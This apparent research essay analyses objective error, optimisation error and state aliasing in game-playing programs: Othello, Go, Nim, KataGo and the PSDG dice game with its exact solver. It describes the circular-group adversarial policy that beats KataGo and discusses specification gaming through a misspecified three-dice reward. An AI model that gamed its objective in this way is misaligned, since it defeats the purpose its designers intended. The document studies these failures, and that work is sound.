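Grabbing points can also hurt a player in Dots and Boxes, but for a different reason. Players take turns drawing a line between neighbouring dots on a grid. Whoever completes the fourth side of a box scores a point and must draw another line. The player with more boxes at the end wins, so the visible points are the true score.

Late in a game of Dots and Boxes, the remaining boxes often form chains, in which drawing any line lets the other player take every box. Suppose two chains of five are left and the opponent has just opened the first. A greedy player takes all five boxes, then has to draw another line, which opens the second chain. The opponent takes those five, so the players split the ten boxes evenly.

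A better player takes three boxes and then draws the line at the far end of the chain. This leaves two boxes with a single undrawn line between them. The opponent can take both by drawing that line, but must then move again and open the second chain. The better player takes all five boxes in that chain and wins the exchange 8–2.

A program that counts boxes finds this sacrifice if it looks far enough ahead. The table shows its lead after it takes the first three boxes and searches a given number of further lines.

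| Further lines searched | Lead after taking the whole chain | Lead after handing back two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | 6 |

When the program looks ahead four lines or fewer, it plays greedily. At five lines the two options tie, and from six onwards it hands back the two boxes. Its reward was correct at every depth, so it lost because of optimisation error. Handing back two boxes shifts the score difference by four in the opponent's favour, since the player gives them up and the opponent gains them. In return, the player takes a second chain of length $b$ that the opponent would otherwise have taken, which shifts the difference back by $2b$. With two chains left, handing back two boxes is therefore better whenever the second chain has more than two.

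If the program's reward counted only the boxes it took on the current turn, it would take all five however deeply it searched, because later turns would not affect its reward. A player with this reward can make the same greedy moves as one that searches too shallowly. Giving both a deeper search would distinguish them, because only the second would change its moves.

### Counting discs too early in Othello

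In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc flips any straight run of opposing discs that it traps between itself and another disc of the same colour. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. The player with more discs when play ends wins.

Beginners at Othello often try to hold more discs from the start, even though discs can change colour many times. Having many exposed discs gives the opponent plenty of legal moves and leaves the player with few. A player who runs short of good moves may have to play next to a corner and let the opponent take it. Nobody can flip a disc in a corner, and that disc helps make the ones beside it permanent.

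Paul Rosenbloom built this knowledge into Iago, one of the strongest Othello programs of the early 1980s. Iago judged positions largely by mobility (the moves each side had or was likely to get) and stability (the discs the opponent could no longer flip). Programs have since become far stronger, but the lesson about early disc counts still applies.

In Othello, the final disc count is the true score, and the count halfway through is a poor forecast of it. A program that searches to the end of the game uses the final count, so the halfway count can't mislead it. Whether a reward for discs causes objective error depends on how the designer adds it up. If the reward for each move is the change in the player's lead, the total is the final lead, which is the true score. If the reward is the size of the current lead, an early lead is counted again on every move it lasts, and the best policy for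 that reward may hold many discs for most of the game and then lose.

### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

Mobility predicts the winner better than disc count does, but it can still be wrong. In most games, searching further ahead reduces the damage from such errors. Around 1980, Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently described mathematical models in which searching further ahead increases it. This effect is called game-tree pathology, and Judea Pearl later analysed its causes.

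A simple version has two legal moves in every position. Each position at the search limit is won or lost independently of the others. The program misjudges each one with a probability of 10%, and these errors are also independent. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent. If the proportion $k$ of won positions is the same at every depth, then $k = 1 - k^2$, so $k$ is about 0.618.

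In a lost position one move before the limit, both successors are won for the opponent, and the program identifies the loss only if it evaluates both correctly. The probability of this is $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so the error rate for lost positions rises from 10% to 19%. The error rate for won positions falls to about 7%, too little to offset that rise.

Suppose a player must choose between one winning move and one losing move, and tosses a coin if they look equally good. The player picks the losing move more often the longer it searches before applying its evaluation.

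| Extra moves searched | Chance of choosing the winning move |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 4 | 81% |

Real games usually avoid this pathology because they break the model's assumptions. A chess player who is a queen ahead will be ahead in most of the positions that follow, so neighbouring positions are far from independent. Nau found that the pathology disappeared in an artificial game where a position's value built up gradually along the line of play. Pearl pointed out that real games also contain early endings, such as checkmates, which a search recognises without error. Evaluations also often become more accurate near the end of a game. In the model above, small errors need to shrink by only about a fifth with each extra move to cancel the pathology.

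A program can have the right reward and still play worse when it searches deeper. The decline is an optimisation error caused by wrong evaluations of the positions where the search stops, and it disappears if the search reaches the end of the game.

### Winning by one point or by twenty

In Go, players place stones to surround territory and capture enemy groups, and the player with more points wins. A program could maximise its final margin or its probability of winning. For a perfect player, this choice does not affect who wins. Winning means finishing with a positive margin, so a player that secures the largest margin it can force will win whenever it can force a win.

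No program can search a full game of Go to the end, so programs have to estimate how each move will turn out, and then the two objectives can disagree. Suppose a program is choosing between a safe move and a risky one, with these estimates:

| Move | If it works | If it fails | Chance of winning | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | win by 1 | lose by 1 | 95% | +0.9 |
| Risky | win by 20 | lose by 10 | 70% | +11 |

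The program that maximises margin takes the risk and loses six times as often. When it is behind, it can be too cautious, choosing a certain one-point loss over a gamble that might win but would probably lose by twenty.

Early Go programs chose moves by averaging the final scores of random simulated games. Around 2006, developers found that counting wins instead made the programs stronger. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, also maximised its probability of winning, and when ahead it often gave up points that a human would have taken. KataGo, an open-source program from 2019, optimises mainly for winning but gives the margin some weight.

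The margin, like the points in one version of the two-move game, ranks individual results correctly but can misrank options whose results are uncertain. The game itself involves no chance; the probabilities arise because the program can't work out the rest of the game.

### Learned blindness under the right reward

A program rewarded only for winning can still fail to learn how to win. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) tested this on normal-play Nim with a program modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, shogi and Go. The program learns by playing against itself. A policy network suggests moves, a value network estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses both to decide which lines to explore.

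Zhou and Riis started their boards with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on, and trained the program separately on five, six and seven heaps. The value network classified each position as won or lost, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy of the value network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% |

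On seven heaps, the policy network was hardly better than random either. The program's rating against its own earlier versions still rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off, so that rating was a poor guide to whether the program had learned the game.

More search did not reliably help. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the largest heap, but the policy network gave 97.4% of its probability to taking eight. The search tried the winning move about once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in more than four million. In a six-heap position where the network favoured wrong moves less strongly, the search found the winning move by 65,536 simulations. An exhaustive search would easily solve the five-heap game, which has few positions, but this kind of search concentrates on the moves the network rates highly.

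Zhou and Riis blame parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. Each column of the nim-sum is a parity, and changing one digit anywhere in the column reverses it. A player who can't see one heap can tell almost nothing about who is winning, whereas a player who can see most of a chess board usually has a good idea. Self-play adds another difficulty because it labels each position by who went on to win, so a late blunder can mislabel every earlier position. In *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023), Zhou and Riis found that networks needed more training to learn parity on longer strings of digits, and that a modest rate of wrong labels could reduce them to guessing.

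Two control experiments support the diagnosis, though neither settles it. In one, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with tables that store a separate entry for each position. On five heaps the tables reached about 80% accuracy, and they chose moves about twice as accurately as the policy network. But the value network had done at least as well as its table, which suggests the problem was in choosing moves rather than judging positions. The experiment also used only the smallest board, where the original program had struggled least.

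In the other control, each player could take objects only from their own heaps. The program learned to play this version correctly within ten rounds, which makes a bug in the code or an unsuitable board description less likely. But removing parity also made the game much simpler, because the best policy is to take one object on every turn. The experiment can't show whether the program succeeded because parity was gone or because the game was simpler.

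### What an unnecessary piece of history can do

Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, a paper he has since revised, proves that one restricted type of network cannot play Nim perfectly on boards of every size. The network has a fixed number of layers, its size grows only moderately with the board, and a limited number of inputs is always enough to switch on any of its units. The proof uses boards with one heap of 2 and any number of heaps of 1. The player to move can always win, by removing the 2 if the number of single objects is even and reducing it to 1 if that number is odd. Choosing correctly therefore requires computing a parity, which such networks can't do for arbitrarily long inputs. (At misère the two answers swap, but the player still needs the parity.)

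The theorem doesn't cover ordinary neural networks, which use signed weights and finer arithmetic, but it suggested a remedy that Riis tested on them. When the nim-sum is zero and the opponent moves, only one heap changes. The player can compare the old and new boards to find that change and make a move that cancels it, without having to calculate the nim-sum of all the heaps. For example, heaps of 3, 5 and 6 have a nim-sum of zero. If the opponent reduces the 5 to 4, the nim-sum changes from 0 to 1, and the player restores it to 0 by reducing the 3 to 2.

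Riis trained two networks on a million examples from Nim boards with 20 heaps of up to 15 objects. One saw only the current board, and the other also saw the board before the opponent's move. The first chose a winning move in at most about 8% of test positions. The second reached 54% after 23 passes through the data and 99.998% after 178. After 23 passes, it got 46,206 of 100,000 positions wrong, and in all but two the change it proposed was wrong only in the last binary digit.

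The current heaps in Nim fully determine the best move, so there was no state aliasing. Adding information to the input is the usual fix for aliasing, but here the earlier board only makes the best move easier to compute. An improvement after adding a feature therefore does not prove that the original description was incomplete.

The result comes from a single training run in which every example included the correct answer. The preceding board always had a nim-sum of zero, so the method can't find a winning first move from an arbitrary position. Riis says he has not shown that a program could discover the method through self-play.

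### Language models at misère Nim

Language models have a different advantage in that they can write out a calculation before they move. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested nine models on misère Nim with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each model played 100 games against a perfect opponent and moved first in half of them. The second player can force a win from this position, so no model could win more than 50 games.

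GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, the strongest models in the test, each won 50 games. Three of the six weaker models also won 50, and the others won 49, 47 and 44. Every win required the move that differs between normal and misère play. A model that followed the normal-play formula to the end would have won no games, so the successful models were pursuing the objective in the rules they were given.

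The models also coped with disguised versions of Nim. In one, players added stones until the heaps reached target sizes, and whoever completed the last heap lost. GPT-5.4 made no mistakes in this version, although only about three quarters of the summaries of its reasoning mentioned Nim. Rada and Lisý suggest that Nim is easy for these models because a compact formula solves it. The same three models each lost all ten of their Connect Four games against a tree-search program that was strong but far from perfect.

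The language models averaged between about 700 and 11,700 tokens (word fragments) per move, which is enough to add up the heaps one at a time. Riis proved that even a very simple network can compute the nim-sum if it reads the heaps in sequence and keeps a running total. Working in sequence may therefore be why the language models succeeded where the self-play program failed. The comparison is loose, though, because the language models played on a board with 384 positions and the self-play program failed on one with 645,120.

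Playing a perfect opponent is also a limited test. When the model moves first, the opponent never lets it reach a winning position, so half the games can't show whether it would take a win. GPT-5 mini won 49 of its 50 winnable games against the perfect opponent but lost 12 of 100 against one that moved at random. A random player is unlikely to find a series of winning replies, so the model probably had a winning position and failed to keep it in most of the 12 games it lost.

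### The circular groups that Go programs misjudge

Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the usual starting position, and an expert if it plays correctly in every position that can arise. A champion need not be an expert if it can steer the game towards positions it knows. An opponent who steers the game elsewhere can reveal that the champion is not an expert.

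In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an adversarial opponent against KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a circular group of stones and then captures the group. The attack worked even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

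KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that one retrained attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and another won 56% against the May 2024 version when it searched 65,536. The original attack had a higher win rate against an undefended KataGo, so the extra training probably made the weakness harder to exploit without removing it.

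KataGo knew the rules, saw the whole board and was trained mainly to win. Giving the margin less weight would probably not help, because losing a huge group also hurts the margin. KataGo lost because of an optimisation error, which a complete search would remove, but nobody can run one on a full-sized Go board. The positions are not especially deep, and according to the 2024 study, a human player can easily handle all of the shapes used in the attacks.

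## A three-dice learner that masters the wrong score

KataGo had the right reward but misjudged some positions. In "Mortal vs Oracle", a small example by Rob McCormack, the learner values its options exactly but loses because its reward is wrong. McCormack, the independent researcher behind PSDG (the Philosopher's Stone Dice Game), presents the example as the simplest case of a problem that the full game complicates.

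The learner, which McCormack calls the Mortal, repeatedly chooses one of three dice and receives a reward for the number on top. It learns to choose the die with the highest top, the Lure, and its estimate of that die's value reaches 1.00. A tiebreak then scores the bottom faces instead. Opposite faces of a standard die add to 7, so the die with the highest top has the lowest bottom. The Mortal loses to an opponent called the Oracle, which accounts for the tiebreak and the relationship between opposite faces.

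### How the estimate reaches 1.00

Suppose the dice show 6, 4 and 2 on top and the reward is the top face divided by 6. These values reproduce McCormack's estimate of 1.00, though they are not his own.

| Die | Top | Reward in training | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Lure | 6 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Middle die | 4 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Low die | 2 | 0.33 | 5 |

This is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. According to PSDG's *Mortal vs Oracle*, the Mortal learns by incremental averaging. It keeps an estimate $Q$ for each die, which we can start at zero. When it chooses a die for the $n$th time and receives a reward $r$, it updates that die's estimate:

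$$Q \leftarrow Q + \frac{1}{n}\,(r - Q).$$

This keeps $Q$ equal to the average of all the rewards from that die so far. The first time the Mortal chooses the Lure, the estimate moves from 0 to 1.00. The second time, the reward is again 1.00, so $r - Q$ is zero and the estimate doesn't change. Averaging is useful when rewards are noisy, but here one try per die is enough. The estimates are then 1.00, 0.67 and 0.33, and more episodes would change neither them nor the preferred die.

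The learner has to try every die. If it picked its first die at random and then always chose the die with the highest estimate, it would stay with the first die forever, because any positive reward would raise that die's estimate above those of the untried dice, which are still zero. A third of such learners would settle on the low die, which has the best bottom face. Occasional random choices prevent a learner from getting stuck, but they also lead every learner to the Lure.

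McCormack elsewhere calls the Mortal a Q-learning agent. Unlike plain averaging, Q-learning adds the estimated value of the next position to each reward. In this example the episode ends after one choice, so there is no next position and the two methods can give identical estimates. McCormack also expects DQN and PPO, two widely used reinforcement learning methods for neural networks, to fail on the same reward. He is right if they optimise it successfully, because any method that maximises the top face chooses the 6.

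### One point gained, one point lost

Let the latent objective be the number on the bottom face. Each die's top and bottom add up to 7, so the same is true of their averages under any policy:

$$\text{average bottom} = 7 - \text{average top}.$$

Every point the learner gains on its proxy therefore lowers its score on the latent objective by exactly one point. With these dice, improving the proxy does harm from the start, whereas in one version of the two-move game, training on points first raised the chance of winning and then lowered it.

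A learner that always chooses the Lure scores 1 on the bottom face, while one that chooses at random averages $(1+3+5)/3 = 3$. A learner that chooses at random a fraction $e$ of the time, and takes the Lure otherwise, averages

$$(1-e)\times 1 + e \times 3 = 1 + 2e.$$

| Policy | Average top | Average bottom | Optimisation error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the Lure | 6 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
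| Random 10% of the time, otherwise the Lure | 5.8 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 3.8 |
| Always random | 4 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Always the low die | 2 | 5 | −4 | 0 |

The objective error is 4 in every row. The optimisation error is zero or negative because any departure from the Lure improves the result.

In his notes on PSDG for machine-learning researchers, McCormack writes that more training compute on a misspecified proxy "tightens confidently wrong behaviour". That is true here while the learner moves from random choice to the Lure and its bottom score falls from 3 to 1. The score can't fall further because no die has a lower bottom face.

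### A single choice and a changing rule

The Mortal makes one choice per episode, so it never has to plan ahead or predict a reply. Backward induction would only mean comparing three numbers. The example shows what objective error is, but it does not test whether a player in a longer game would notice the mismatch or could recover from it.

It also doesn't test McCormack's broader claim that the failure persists even with perfect knowledge of the rules. The Mortal never learns about the tiebreak or about opposite faces. The Oracle knows both and wins, but it also has the right objective, so comparing the two players can't show which difference matters.

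The scoring rule also changes after training, which McCormack calls a "deployment regime change". If the bottom face was always going to decide the winner, the reward was wrong from the first episode. But if the top face did count during training, the reward was right at the time, and the learner failed because the rule changed.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses a set of small test environments to separate these two kinds of failure. Each agent is scored by a performance function that it can't see. If the agent's reward differs from that function, the environment poses a specification problem. If the two agree and the agent can still do badly, for instance because conditions change after training, it poses a robustness problem. The Mortal could belong in either category, depending on which face its designer cared about during training. Neither case is goal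 misgeneralisation, because the Mortal pursues exactly the score it was given. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent trained on a correct reward learns a different goal that happened to fit the training data.

If the rule really did change, letting the Mortal continue to learn would help, though perhaps slowly. Suppose it chose the Lure 900 times in training and each of the other dice once. Counted in points rather than sixths, its estimates are 6, 4 and 2. The Lure now pays 1 point instead of 6, but the old rewards remain in the average. After 600 more choices the Lure's estimate is

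$$\frac{900\times 6 + 600 \times 1}{1500} = 4,$$

which only ties with the middle die. More training did not change which die the Mortal preferred, but it made that preference slower to unlearn. A learner that moved its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward would need only five choices to drop below 4. Without exploration, neither learner would return to the low die, because its old estimate of 2 is less than the 3 points that the middle die now pays.

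Calling the second rule a tiebreak raises another difficulty, since a tiebreak usually decides only some games. Suppose the bottom face counts in a fraction $q$ of games and the top face counts in the rest. A die with top $t$ then averages

$$(1-q)\,t + q\,(7-t).$$

When $q$ is 1/2, every die averages 3.5 points. When $q$ is smaller, the Lure has the highest average, so rewarding the top face leads to the best choice. If the goal is to maximise average points, the proxy is misspecified only when the bottom face counts in more than half of the games.

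### The objection that the failure is built in

One objection is that anyone who rewards the top face and then scores the bottom face will get this result. McCormack calls this "partly fair" in PSDG's *FAQ*. He says that he deliberately trained the learner on the visible score to isolate the mismatch, and that he aims to study mechanism and measurement rather than to express "surprise that a wrong reward exists".

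The reply justifies using the example to show the mechanism. Noise, difficult search and unfinished training play no part in the learner's failure, so the reader can see the effect of the wrong objective alone. The reply gives less support for treating the example as a measurement, because the printed faces determine the result before anyone runs the program. We also can't use a deliberately designed mismatch to estimate how often people write such rewards by accident.

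The choice of the bottom face also makes the failure as severe as possible. The four side faces of a standard die add up to 14, so they average 3.5 whatever is on top. If the tiebreak scored a randomly chosen side face, the three dice would be equally good on average, and preferring the Lure would do no harm on average. The full game's tiebreak doesn't reproduce the reversal either, because under the rules of PSDG, drafted dice stay as they are and only separate dice called Red Crystals move.

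In PSDG's *Related work*, McCormack places the example alongside earlier work on specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose. He does not claim to have found a new kind of failure. In his guide to reading PSDG, he writes that a dice game proves "nothing, directly" about the most advanced AI models.

### Which changes repair it

The simplest fix is to reward the bottom face. The same learner, with the same update rule and no extra information, then tries each die, receives 1, 3 and 5 points, and settles on the low die. If the reward still includes the top face, the bottom face must carry more weight, because the two add up to 7 on every die and equal weights would give every die the same reward.

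A learner given the rule that opposite faces sum to 7, and the objective of a high bottom face, needs no training. It subtracts each top face from 7 and chooses the die with the lowest top face. The Oracle wins this way, and McCormack acknowledges in the technical summary of PSDG that it succeeds because it receives the full specification. The rule would not help a learner that still maximised the top face.

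| What the learner maximises | What it has to go on | Its choice | Bottom score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top face | Rewards from trying each die | The Lure | 1 |
| Top face | The same rewards, plus a view of every bottom face | The Lure | 1 |
| Top face | The tiebreak rule and the rule about opposite faces | The Lure | 1 |
| Bottom face | Rewards from trying each die | Low die | 5 |
| Bottom face | The tops and the rule about opposite faces, without training | Low die | 5 |
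| Bottom face | The tops alone, without the rule or training | A guess | 3 on average |

The second row shows why adding the bottom face to the inputs doesn't fix the problem. The learner can already tell the three dice apart, and its reward depends only on the top face. With the extra input, it learns that the die with 6 on top and 1 underneath gives a reward of 1.00, and it still chooses that die. As with the earlier choice between X and Y, its training is the same whether tops or bottoms decide the game.

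McCormack blurs this point when he calls the example a "representation failure" and writes that more elaborate learners would fail "until the objective or representation changes". For the three dice, changing the representation alone makes no difference. His advice for AI safety researchers on PSDG, to fix the objective "and usually the representation", is more accurate.

The representation would matter if the top face did not determine the bottom. Suppose the learner had to choose between two non-standard dice that both showed 6 on top, one with 1 underneath and the other with 5, and that their positions changed at random. Even if it were rewarded for the bottom face, it could not tell which die to choose unless its input included the bottom faces. This would be state aliasing, and the learner would need both the right reward and the extra input.

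The FAQ also addresses the complaint that PSDG's failures are just "bad feature engineering", meaning that a programmer left visible information out of the inputs. McCormack considers this partly fair as a criticism of the code but wrong as a dismissal, because real systems also leave out available information. His answer applies to the full game, where side faces that look unimportant can decide later scoring, but not to the three dice, where the learner fails even with complete inputs.

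### The code is not public

McCormack advertises the example as "runnable code, exact regret numbers" in his short introduction to PSDG for AI safety researchers. But on the demo's page, he says that the program exists only in his private development copy and cannot be downloaded from the website. His public repository, *PSDG*, contains a Python solver and benchmarks for the full game, but not the three-dice program.

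Outsiders therefore can't yet use his program to check its die values, its reward scale or the regret it reports. The main result needs little checking, because anyone can rebuild such a learner in a few lines of code and the reversal follows from the faces of the dice. McCormack says he built PSDG because an earlier project, Entropy Checkers, lacked an exact solver strong enough for others to verify its claims easily. The full game does have a public solver, so outsiders can test his claims about it.

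## The full dice game and what its exact solver measures

The three-dice learner makes a single choice, but in the full Philosopher's Stone Dice Game, two players make six draft picks between them and exchange dice before anyone scores. The game is still small enough for a solver to work through every continuation, so we can check how a mistake affects who wins.

### From the opening roll to the tiebreak

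PSDG's *Rules in brief* gives the current rules. Each player rolls a red die, the Red Crystal, and rerolls any 6. The players also roll six grey dice, which they line up between them. Nobody rolls anything after that. Both players sit on the same side of the table, so they see the same top and front of every die. A die written (2, 6) has 2 on top and 6 on the front.

Player A picks a grey die, then B, and so on until each has three. A player who takes a die keeps the same face on top but chooses which of the four side faces to show.

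Each player then gives the other a grey die. The choice depends on the numbers on top of the three grey dice and the giver's own crystal. If all four numbers differ, the giver may choose any grey die. If a number repeats, the giver must choose a grey die with that number on top, or with the lower repeated number if there are two pairs. The giver also chooses which side face the other player receives. Under the standard rules, both players reveal their gifts at the same time.

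A grey die scores one point if its top is 6 or matches the top of its owner's crystal. After the first scoring, the players tip every grey die so that its side face becomes its top, and they score again. The higher total wins. If the totals are equal, the players leave the grey dice as they are and turn their crystals up to three times, scoring the grey dice against the new crystal tops after each turn. The first player to lead wins, and the game is a draw if nobody leads after the third turn.

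PSDG's *YouTube demo & tutorial* follows a complete game in which, according to the solver, both players choose optimal moves.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Crystal | (2, 6) | (1, 2) |
| Dice after the draft | (2, 1), (2, 1), (6, 2) | (3, 1), (4, 1), (5, 1) |
| Gift to the other player | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Dice after the gifts | (2, 1), (3, 1), (6, 2) | (2, 1), (4, 1), (5, 1) |
| First scoring | 2 | 0 |
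| Second scoring | 1 | 3 |

A has to give away a 2, because 2 is on two of its dice and on its crystal. B's four tops all differ, so B can choose. The totals are 3–3, and A wins at the third turn of the crystals.

The tutorial and the rulebook differ on the second turn. In the tutorial, A's crystal shows 6, then 5, then 1. Under the rulebook, players flip the crystal at the second turn so that its bottom becomes its top. The face opposite 6 is 1, so A's crystal would go from 6 straight to 1, and A would win one turn earlier. The winner is the same in this game but could differ in others. The solver's line of play reaches the second turn in 1,066 of the 5,000 games in McCormack's main benchmark. If the solver uses the tutorial's sequence, some of its results may be wrong under the printed rules.

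### A visible point that the gift takes away

The gift rule can cancel points that a player seems to have secured in the draft. Suppose A's crystal shows 3, and A can finish the draft with either of two sets of dice.

| | Dice 3, 5, 6 | Dice 2, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring tops before the gift | 2 | 1 |
| Die that A gives | the 3, by rule | the 2, by choice |
| Dice that A keeps | 5, 6 | 5, 6 |
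| Scoring tops among those kept | 1 | 1 |

A player rewarded for scoring tops at the end of the draft prefers 3, 5 and 6. The 3 scores because it matches the crystal, but the match also makes a pair, so A has to give the 3 away. Both sets leave A with 5 and 6. If B's crystal also shows 3, the set with the 3 is worse for A, because the 3 then scores for B.

The same thing happens to any single die that matches its owner's crystal, unless a lower pair has to go instead. A player who wants to keep a matching die can take two, as A does in the tutorial game.

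This is a small example of objective error. A deeper search for the highest count before the gift would still lead to 3, 5 and 6, whereas a solver that optimises for winning takes the gift into account. Counting points after the gift would also make the reward much safer.

McCormack ran a related test in which the program recorded A's second pick as a 6, whatever the die showed, and both sides then played optimally. This raised A's win rate by about 1.4 percentage points with four grey dice but lowered it by about 21 points with six. In PSDG, he attributes the drop to the way the gift rule and the scoring interact. A second 6 can hurt because it forms a pair with the first, and A must then give B a die that scores whatever B's crystal shows, unless A has a lower pair.

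### Equal tops and different positions

A program that records only the tops of the dice can't play the game correctly. Suppose A's crystal shows 3, B's shows 1, and A holds dice with 2, 4 and 5 on top. No number repeats, so A may give any of them. The side faces could be either of these:

| | Die with 2 on top | Die with 4 on top | Die with 5 on top | Best gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One board | 6 | 6 | 1 | the 5 |
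| Another board | 1 | 6 | 6 | the 2 |

None of the top faces scores points in the first scoring. In the second, a die with 6 on its side is worth a point to A, so A should give away the die with 1 on its side, turning it to show 3 or 4 so that it is worth nothing to B. This leaves A with two points from its own dice, rather than the one it would have after giving away either of the others.

This is state aliasing. If the program encodes only the top faces, the two boards look identical to it, so it makes the same gift on both and must be wrong on at least one, even if its reward is winning and it searches without mistakes. It may also learn that the game is random, because the same gift from what looks like the same position sometimes leaves two points and sometimes one. McCormack makes this point in PSDG. Adding the side faces to the input would remove the apparent randomness.

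In PSDG, everything that affects how play can continue is on the table, provided that the program records the side faces and the crystals as well as the tops. How the dice got there doesn't matter. McCormack therefore goes too far when he contrasts PSDG with chess and writes that in his game "the board is not the state". Chess is a better example of history mattering, because castling depends on earlier moves.

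Neither board should arise if A drafts well. A could have shown a 6 instead of a 1 on any of these dice, and showing a 6 is never a disadvantage. A 6 scores in the second scoring and at every turn of the tiebreak. Side faces don't affect which die a player must give, and if the player gives the die away, its side face changes anyway. The tutorial warns against showing a 6 out of habit, but under the printed rules there is no reason to show anything else when a 6 is available.

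The side faces of the crystals can still cause aliasing for a player who drafts well. Suppose A gives B a die with 5 on top, B's crystal shows 2, and the main scorings will end level. A can turn the die to show 1, 3, 4 or 6. If the crystal's side face is 1, it will show 1 at the first turn of the tiebreak, so A should avoid 1 and choose 3 or 4. If the side face is 4, A should choose 1, the only one of the four that never scores for B. The two positions have the same top faces but share no correct move.

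### What happens when B leaves the expected line

McCormack's main benchmark uses 5,000 random openings. The solver records a best line of play for each, with a move for both players at every stage. When both follow it, A wins 3,663 games, B wins 399 and 938 are draws, according to PSDG's *Philosopher's Stone Dice Game*.

In the "blunder" test, both players follow this line until B's last pick. Only one die remains at that point, so B can choose only its side face, and it picks at random from the faces that the solver did not choose. A then either recomputes its best gift for the dice actually on the table or gives the die recorded in the original line.

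| B's last pick | A's gift | B's gift | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's choice | Best | Best | 399 |
| Another side face | Recomputed | Best, with either timing | 287 |
| Another side face | Fixed in advance | Best reply after seeing A's gift | 427 |
| Another side face | Fixed in advance | Simultaneous with A's gift | 347 |

PSDG reports that 284 of the 287 wins come from openings that B wins anyway with best play, although McCormack's machine-learning page in PSDG presents the 287 as a worse player beating an optimal one. B failed to win from the other 115 openings it could have won because it left the solver's line. A did nothing wrong in the 284 games, because no policy could have saved it if B played correctly, and B still played well enough to win.

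The fixed gift raises B's wins above 287 by 140 when B sees the gift first and by 60 when the players reveal together. These extra wins are commitment error, since A would have avoided those losses by recomputing. They aren't objective error, because A chose both its draft picks and its recorded gift to win the game, never to maximise visible points. The table leaves out any games in which the fixed gift turned a win for A into a draw.

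Comparing the fixed-gift results with 399 mixes up two effects. B lost a net 112 wins by changing its side face, and A's fixed gift then restored 140 or 60, giving totals of 427 and 347. Only the first is above 399. McCormack writes in PSDG and in his technical summary that both fixed-gift results are above the figure for optimal play, but the lower one is 6.9%, compared with 8.0% for optimal play. His safety overview in PSDG also gives 5.7% to 8.5% as the range of defeats for a fixed policy, although the 5.7% is for the player that recomputes.

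B can blunder only in openings where it starts with at least a draw. If A can force a win from the opening and has followed the solver's line, all four of B's possible side faces lose against correct play. Choosing a different one then can't make B's result worse against correct play, and it may be the better choice against an opponent whose gift is fixed.

### Why the recorded gift loses

PSDG's *Blunder wins (worked example)* gives one opening in enough detail to check by hand. A can force a win from it. Before the gifts, the players have these dice:

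| | Crystal | Grey dice |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 3) | (2, 1), (4, 6), (5, 1) |
| B | (3, 1) | (1, 3), (3, 1), (5, 1) |

The solver predicted that B would choose (1, 2) instead of (1, 3). Each player has one die that matches its own crystal, so A must give the 2 and B must give the 3. Each can choose only the side face of the gift.

A's recorded gift shows a 1. With this gift, A wins the main scorings 1–0 on the expected line. But B chose a 3 instead, which matches its crystal and scores in the second scoring, making the totals 1–1. At the first turn of the tiebreak, A's crystal shows 3 and B's shows 1. A scores one point, from its 6. B scores two, one of them from the 1 that A gave it.

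If A recomputes, it can show a 4 instead. B then scores only one point at the first turn, and A wins at a later turn under either version of the tiebreak. A could also have avoided the problem by showing 6 on its 5 in the draft. With the other moves unchanged, A would then have won the main scorings 2–1 even with the recorded gift.

The solver distinguishes only wins, draws and losses, so it rates 4 and 1 equally because both faces win on the expected line. This also explains a strange move in the tutorial game, where A gives B a die showing 1 on its side although B's crystal shows 1. The move gives B a point in the second scoring. If A had shown 3 or 4, it would have won 3–2 without a tiebreak.

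A small addition to the solver would have solved this problem without any recomputing. For each gift $g$ that A could make, let $c(g)$ be a list of four costs. The first is the number of points A gives up plus the number B gains in the two main scorings. The other three are the same sums for the three turns of the tiebreak. A's final lead is also a list of four numbers, and the first one that isn't zero decides the game:

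$$\text{lead} = K - c(g) + d.$$

Here $K$ is the lead before any gifts, and $d$ is the effect of B's gift. Neither depends on A's gift. A should therefore pick the gift with the lowest first cost, break ties by the second cost, and so on. This gift is at least as good as any other, whatever dice B holds and whatever B gives.

In the example, A must give the 2, so it only has to compare side faces.

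| Side face of A's gift | Cost in the main scorings | Cost at the first turn of the tiebreak |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

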